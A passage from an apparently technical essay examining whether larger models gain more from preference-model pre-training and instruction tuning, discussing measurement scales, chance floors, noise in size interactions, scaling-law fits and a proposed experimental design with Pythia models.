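In the other study, *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained models to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. They trained five versions of the object detector YOLO11, with 2.6 to 57 million parameters, on between 10% and 100% of the training images, using three random seeds for each combination. At the middle of three image resolutions, the average scores from the smallest version to the largest were 0.433, 0.441, 0.436, 0.413 and 0.429, where 1 is perfect. The larger versions were slightly worse, or at best no better.

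Every detector started from parameters trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Without detectors trained from scratch for comparison, the experiment can't measure what pre-training added at any size. COCO has no category for solar panels, so a detector trained on it couldn't label one even if it had learned useful features such as edges and textures. The detectors' failure to find more than a few solar panels before fine-tuning therefore doesn't support Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi's claim that pre-training added nothing useful. Similarly, a language model with a new, random value head ranks responses no better than chance, yet its pre-training is extremely valuable once fine-tuning begins.

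If they are nevertheless right about COCO, their result fits the 2021 pattern better than it seems to. Larger models would have had no advantage on scarce data because their pre-training was useless, much as the from-scratch models in the Python transfer experiments stopped improving with size. Another possible explanation is that all five versions used the same learning rate, which may have suited the small ones best.

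### How instruction tuning stopped harming small models

Instruction tuning gives the clearest reason not to assume a fixed size threshold. In this method, developers train a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new instructions. Like PMP, it is an extra stage after general pre-training. Researchers measure its benefit on tasks left out of the training, often with no labelled examples.

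In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested FLAN, their version of instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. They used models with 422 million to 137 billion parameters. FLAN improved performance on new kinds of task for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity and left none for new ones.

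A year later, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022) reported gains at every model size. The smallest model, a version of T5 with 80 million parameters, was a hundredth of the size at which FLAN had hurt performance.

The new training mixture had more than 1,800 tasks, some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and the base models and tests were also different. Nobody reran the original experiment with one change at a time, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. But the explanation based on capacity looks doubtful, because if 40 tasks had filled a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,800 should have been far too many for one with 80 million.

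Even the newer results are mixed on whether larger models gain more. In the T5 family, the average gain rose from about 6 points at 80 million parameters to about 27 at 11 billion. In PaLM, another family of Google models, it fell from 15.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 9.4 at 540 billion. But the largest PaLM model started with a much higher score, and as a share of the remaining errors, its gain was slightly larger than the 8-billion-parameter model's (18% against 17%).

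Instruction tuning did harm small models in the FLAN experiments, but those experiments used one training mixture and one family of models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model gained more from instruction tuning than the 540-billion-parameter one did, so the FLAN result is not a general rule about size.

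## How much can a few model sizes establish?

With two model sizes, researchers can show that one model gained more than the other. With five or seven, they can show a trend, but only if they measure each gain precisely. The published gains are too noisy to reveal much about the trend's shape. If something else changes with size, such as the amount of training text per parameter, testing more sizes cannot show that size itself is responsible. The result can also depend on how researchers express the gain, because either model can appear to gain more from the same four scores (each model with and without pre-training).

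### Points, errors and log-odds

OffsetBias is one of the adversarial tests that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate WorldPM. The style-corrected scores after fine-tuning on 7,000 labels were as follows.

| Model | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Points gained | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 78.87% | 86.60% | 7.7 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 72B | 83.14% | 89.76% | 6.6 | 39% | 0.58 |

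The smaller model gained more percentage points of accuracy, but the larger one eliminated a larger share of its errors. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate. On that scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same gain as going from 90% to 93.1%. The larger model gained very slightly more by this measure.

All three measures are legitimate. Points are useful for counting mistakes, while the share of errors removed is a fairer measure for a model that already made few errors. Log-odds suit reward models because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two scores. But accuracy averages over easy and hard pairs, so equal gains in log-odds don't necessarily mean equal amounts of learning.

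Some results hold on any scale that gives higher accuracy a higher value. On a programming test, WorldPM raised the 7B model's accuracy from 72.2% to 73.6% and the 72B model's from 70.5% to 78.8%. The larger model started lower and finished higher, so its gain is larger on any such scale. The same is true of a model that improves while the other gets worse.

By this standard, the 72B model gained more on four of the 18 tests and the 7B model gained more on three. On the other 11, including OffsetBias, some scale would reverse the answer, though that scale might be a strange one.

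The 2021 claim would be well supported on this point if the small models really gained nothing, because a gain of zero is zero on every scale. But it is hard to distinguish a gain of zero from one too small to detect.

### How a floor can look like a threshold

Small gains are hardest to see when a model's accuracy is close to chance. If a reward model identifies the better response in a share k of the pairs and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is 50% + k/2.

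Suppose the log-odds of k rise by 1 with each step up through the seven model sizes of 2021, and the auxiliary stage adds another 1 at every size. The stage then helps every model exactly as much as one step up in size. These are the resulting accuracies, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model size | Without auxiliary stage | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 50.1% | 50.3% | 0.2 |
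| 42 million | 50.3% | 50.9% | 0.6 |
| 197 million | 50.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 |
| 810 million | 52.4% | 56.0% | 3.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 56.0% | 63.4% | 7.5 |
| 13 billion | 63.4% | 75.0% | 11.6 |
| 52 billion | 75.0% | 86.6% | 11.6 |

With a couple of points of noise, the three smallest models would appear to gain nothing and the three largest would clearly benefit. A reader would probably report a threshold near 1 billion parameters, although nothing special happens there.

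Converting accuracy to log-odds doesn't solve this, because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. The 13-million-parameter model's gain would be about 0.01 and the 13-billion-parameter model's about 0.55. Researchers could instead estimate k and take its log-odds, but near chance they would be dividing one noisy estimate by another. Measuring a gain of 0.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 500,000 test pairs.

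Loss is often more sensitive than accuracy because it can improve even when the ranking of a pair doesn't change. But loss also has a chance level, 0.69, which a model gets by giving both responses the same score. That is the best a model can do if it can't distinguish the better response, so its loss stays near 0.69 until it has learned something useful.

The better remedy is an easier test. If small models score 60% or 65% on it without the auxiliary stage, the test can show whether adding that stage helps them.

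### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have argued about the same problem in language models generally. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities, which they call emergent, appear only in larger models and can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of measure creates many of these jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

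*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal example of the mechanism. Let a hidden score z rise steadily with scale s:

z = a · log s + b

If a benchmark records success only when z exceeds a fixed value, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at one model size even though z rises smoothly. Exact-match scoring of long answers works much like this, and so does the group scoring in three of the 2021 tests.

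The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some jumps remain even when the measure changes. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer's group used to detect emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That is below the group's cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

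*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two collections of exam-style questions, scored by accuracy and by two continuous measures, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. So continuous measures can remove some apparent thresholds but not all.

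A third explanation is luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds at each size, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The runs fell into two groups, those that could add these longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a plot of one run per size could show either a jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seed.

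They found something similar in Qwen2.5 models after replacing the final attention layer and output head with random parameters. They retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One stayed near 0% accuracy because it never learned the answer format, and the other reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around 25% or more. The split at 0.5 billion also appeared in the loss, so accuracy scoring did not create it.

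Attaching a new value head to a language model is a similar operation, and the 2021 paper reports no repeated seeds. Suppose the chance that a model benefits from PMP rises gradually across the seven sizes: 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. A single run at each size would then show a clean switch from no benefit to benefit 37% of the time, and the size at which it switched would vary between experiments. Averaging over seven tests makes this less likely if chance affects each test independently, but not if the variation comes from the auxiliary run, which all seven tests share.

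### Noise in a difference of differences

Even without two groups of runs, a size interaction is noisy because it combines four scores. If a model gets 80% of 500 test pairs right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if researchers drew another 500 pairs of the same kind. A gain is the difference between two such scores, which raises the standard error to 2.5 points if their errors are independent. The interaction is the difference between two gains, which raises it to 3.6 points, so even an interaction of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

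The errors usually aren't independent, because all four models take the same test and tend to fail on the same hard pairs. Much of that shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. If every two models have the same correlation ρ between their item-by-item results, the standard error of the interaction is

3.6 × √(1 − ρ) points

A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.5 points, and 0.75 lowers it to 1.8. Researchers can measure this directly if they keep the result for each test pair. They calculate the interaction for each pair, average these values, and find the standard error of that average in the usual way. Published averages alone don't allow this.

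A test would need about 6,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level if the correlation were 0.5, or 12,500 if it were zero. Many reward-model tests are much smaller. The test of factual errors in chat probably has 258 pairs, because every published WorldPM score on it is a multiple of 1/258. The 7B model's corrected gain on that test is 2.7 points larger than the 72B model's, but the standard error of this difference would be about 5 points without pairing.

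Testing on more pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results from 485 language models for *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* and found that the random starting point could change the loss by up to 4%. Fine-tuning on 500 labels adds more variation, because the result might depend on which 500 are used.

If repeated runs vary by a standard deviation of 1 point, an interaction calculated from one run of each model has a standard error of 2 points, however large the test set. Eight runs of each model would reduce it to 0.7 points. Repeating runs is practical in some fields. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trained every model five times and averaged the predictions.

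### The 18 WorldPM tests again

WorldPM reports only one run of each model, so we can't measure training noise, but we can check how much the interaction varies from test to test. These are the results at 7,000 labels.

| Measure | Average extra gain of the 72B model | Standard error | Tests on which it gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected accuracy, points | +0.6 | 0.9 | 8 of 18 |
| Corrected accuracy, log-odds | +0.03 | 0.07 | 10 of 18 |
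| Raw accuracy, points | −1.6 | 1.5 | 10 of 18 |

None of the three averages is distinguishable from zero. For corrected accuracy in points, the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.4, which includes a meaningful advantage for either model. The median interaction is −0.3, so the positive average depends on a few large differences. In the raw scores, by contrast, a few large gains for the 7B model outweigh a narrow majority of tests that favour the 72B model.

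The 18 tests are not a random sample of everything a reward model might have to judge, although these standard errors treat them as one. Wang and colleagues took them from a handful of benchmarks, and two of them use problems from the same mathematics collection. All 18 scores for a given model also come from one training run. If that run went unusually well, all the scores could be too high, and the spread between tests wouldn't reveal it.

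Whether the 72B model comes out ahead on average also depends on the choice of tests, because its lead in the corrected scores comes from the objective tests. These make up 44% of the collection, and the model would fall behind on average if they made up less than 27%. Developers could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same models, depending on whether they are building a coding assistant or a companionship app.

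### What two, five and seven sizes can identify

With two model sizes, researchers can estimate the average change in the gain from pre-training between them, but not whether the gain rose steadily, jumped at some point or peaked in the middle.

A fitted curve needs more. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the most popular form of scaling law, which for model size alone is

loss = E + A · N^(−α)

Such a curve has three unknowns (E, A and α), so infinitely many of them pass through two points. Three sizes are just enough to solve for the unknowns, with none left over to check the fit. To find how the pre-training gain scales, researchers would fit one curve with the auxiliary stage and one without, then subtract. The two fits have six unknowns in total, and the difference between two uncertain curves is more uncertain than either curve.

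Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe number for predicting the loss of a larger model, though they say more would be better. Measuring a gain is a harder problem. They list scaling laws for the difference between two training methods as an open question, and the pre-training gain is such a difference. They also warn that one model with anomalous results can spoil a fit, which is harder to notice with only five models.

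Adding more model sizes does surprisingly little to make the estimated slope more precise if each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points and researchers fit a straight line to the gains at sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between the same two extremes.

| Number of sizes | Standard error of the change from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points |
| 7 | 2.3 points |

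Going from two sizes to seven reduces the error by only a fifth. To find out only whether the largest model gains more than the smallest, it is better to spend most of the budget on repeat runs of those two sizes.

Intermediate model sizes help show how the gain changes with size, but even seven sizes may not be enough to establish the shape of that relationship. The gains in the floor example follow a smooth curve by construction. A straight line fits them with a root-mean-square error of 1.3 points, and a sudden step between 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters with an error of 1.6. With 2 points of noise in each gain, we could not reliably distinguish the curve, the line and the step. If there were a step, seven sizes would only narrow it down to the gap between two neighbouring models, which here differ in size by more than a factor of three.

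The same straight line is even less accurate when extrapolated. It predicts a gain of 14 points for a model four times larger than the largest one, but the true gain in the example is 7.5 points because accuracy has begun to approach its ceiling.

Real extrapolations can also fail badly. Choshen and colleagues tried to predict the loss of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from smaller models in the same family, taking the effect of size from earlier research. The error was 37% when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters and still 15% from 30 billion.

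Researchers have no firm standard for how many data points a scaling law needs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Those that reported how many data points they fitted their laws to used anywhere from four to several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. The survey also found no consensus on how far a law can be extrapolated.

Most of these laws predict loss, and scores on particular tasks behave less regularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Scores on a test of commonsense questions improved smoothly in one study but irregularly in another, which used a different format and number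 of answer choices. An average over seven or 18 tests can therefore look smooth even when scores on few of the individual tests do.

### What else changes with size

Even a precise trend across model sizes may be caused by something other than size, such as the learning rate. Li and colleagues trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate was four times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Using one rate for every size greatly changed the fitted scaling law.

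If the learning rate suits large models better, small ones will seem to learn less from the auxiliary stage. The choice of rate can also bias the comparison between models trained with and without that stage, since a model that has already learned to compare responses may need a lower rate than one with a new value head. Tuning the rate only for the model with the auxiliary stage would inflate the gain.

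The amount of text per parameter is harder to deal with. When every model reads the same number of tokens T, as in 2021,

log(T / N) = log T − log N

Since T is fixed, a model's size completely determines its tokens per parameter. A regression can't separate the two effects with seven sizes, and adding more sizes wouldn't help. Giving each model text in proportion to its size wouldn't help either, because size would then determine the total amount of text. Separating the effects requires training models of the same size on different amounts of text.

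Researchers face the same choice with the auxiliary data. Giving every model the same forum votes is useful to a developer who has one dataset and wants to know which model to train on it. Giving larger models more votes, as the POLAR researchers did with their own data, is useful to a developer who can collect as much data as the model can use. The gain from pre-training could grow with model size under one rule and shrink under the other.

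Combining models from different families gives more sizes, but the models then also differ in data and design. Choshen and colleagues found that all five parameters of their scaling law often differed greatly between families. Six models from three families, with two sizes in each, are therefore closer to three separate comparisons of two sizes than to one comparison of six.

Li and colleagues also found that the fitted law could change substantially when they left embedding parameters out of the count.

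### An adequate experiment

Training every combination of model size and label budget several times, both with and without the auxiliary stage, would avoid most of these problems. In the Japanese medical-records study, Aratake and colleagues used a grid of such combinations but pre-trained each model only once.

Pythia would be a good starting point for reward models. It is an open family of language models with eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, and the developers released many versions saved partway through training. Four of the sizes are at or below the supposed threshold of 1 billion parameters, and four are above it. But the models are old and fairly weak, so the tests would have to be easy enough for the small ones to score above chance.

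The design could be as follows:

1. Use all eight sizes, with label budgets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 pairs.
2. Repeat the auxiliary stage five times at each size, with different seeds. Repeating only the fine-tuning would leave the luck of a single auxiliary run in every result.
3. For each repeat, draw a new set of labels, and give the same set to the versions with and without the auxiliary stage.
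4. Tune the learning rate and the number of passes separately for every size, budget and version. At 500 labels, any pairs used for tuning should count towards the budget.
5. Test every model on at least 6,000 pairs, including material from sources it was not trained on, and publish the result for each pair.
6. Repeat part of the grid with versions of the larger models saved earlier in pre-training, so that models of different sizes have the same number of tokens per parameter.

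The main grid consists of 320 fine-tuning runs and 40 auxiliary runs. With WorldPM's 30 billion tokens of forum data, the auxiliary runs would take roughly 15,000 hours on a single modern AI chip, assuming 400 trillion operations a second. A well-funded academic group could run these experiments. If repeated runs vary by 1 point, the difference in gain between the smallest and largest models would have a standard error of about 0.7 points before counting noise from the test. That is small enough to detect a 2-point difference most of the time.

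One regression can then use all the results. Let S be the base-10 logarithm of model size in billions of parameters and B the base-10 logarithm of the label budget divided by 500. Let P be 1 for models that had the auxiliary stage and 0 for the others. The log-odds of ranking a test pair correctly are

β₀ + β₁S + β₂B + β₃P + β₄SB + β₅PS + β₆PB + β₇PSB + u + v

Here u is a separate adjustment for each training run, and v is one for each test pair. They stop the regression from treating thousands of answers from one model as independent experiments. The regression should also let the effect of the auxiliary stage differ between tests.

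The gain from the auxiliary stage, in log-odds, consists of the terms that contain P:

gain = β₃ + β₅S + β₆B + β₇SB

At 500 labels B is zero, so the gain from pre-training is β₃ + β₅S. The size interaction, β₅, is the extra gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, and β₇ is the change in that interaction when labels increase tenfold. The 2021 pattern requires β₅ to be positive and β₇ to be negative.

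Suppose β₃ is 0.2, β₅ is 0.1 and β₇ is −0.05. At 500 labels, the gain is 0.1 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.3 for one with 10 billion. If both models would score 70% without the auxiliary stage, those gains would raise their scores by 2.1 and 5.9 percentage points. At 5,000 labels, the interaction falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

To test for a threshold, researchers can add a term β₈P·max(0, S), which lets the gain start rising faster at 1 billion parameters. They should keep it only if it improves predictions for a size left out of the fit. Since the regression assumes that log-odds are the right scale, they should also fit a version with a floor:

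accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−x))

where x is the same sum of terms as before. If β₅ is positive in the first version and near zero in the second, the larger models' extra gain may come from the floor. If it stays positive in both, and among models matched on tokens per parameter, the case for a real effect of size is much stronger.
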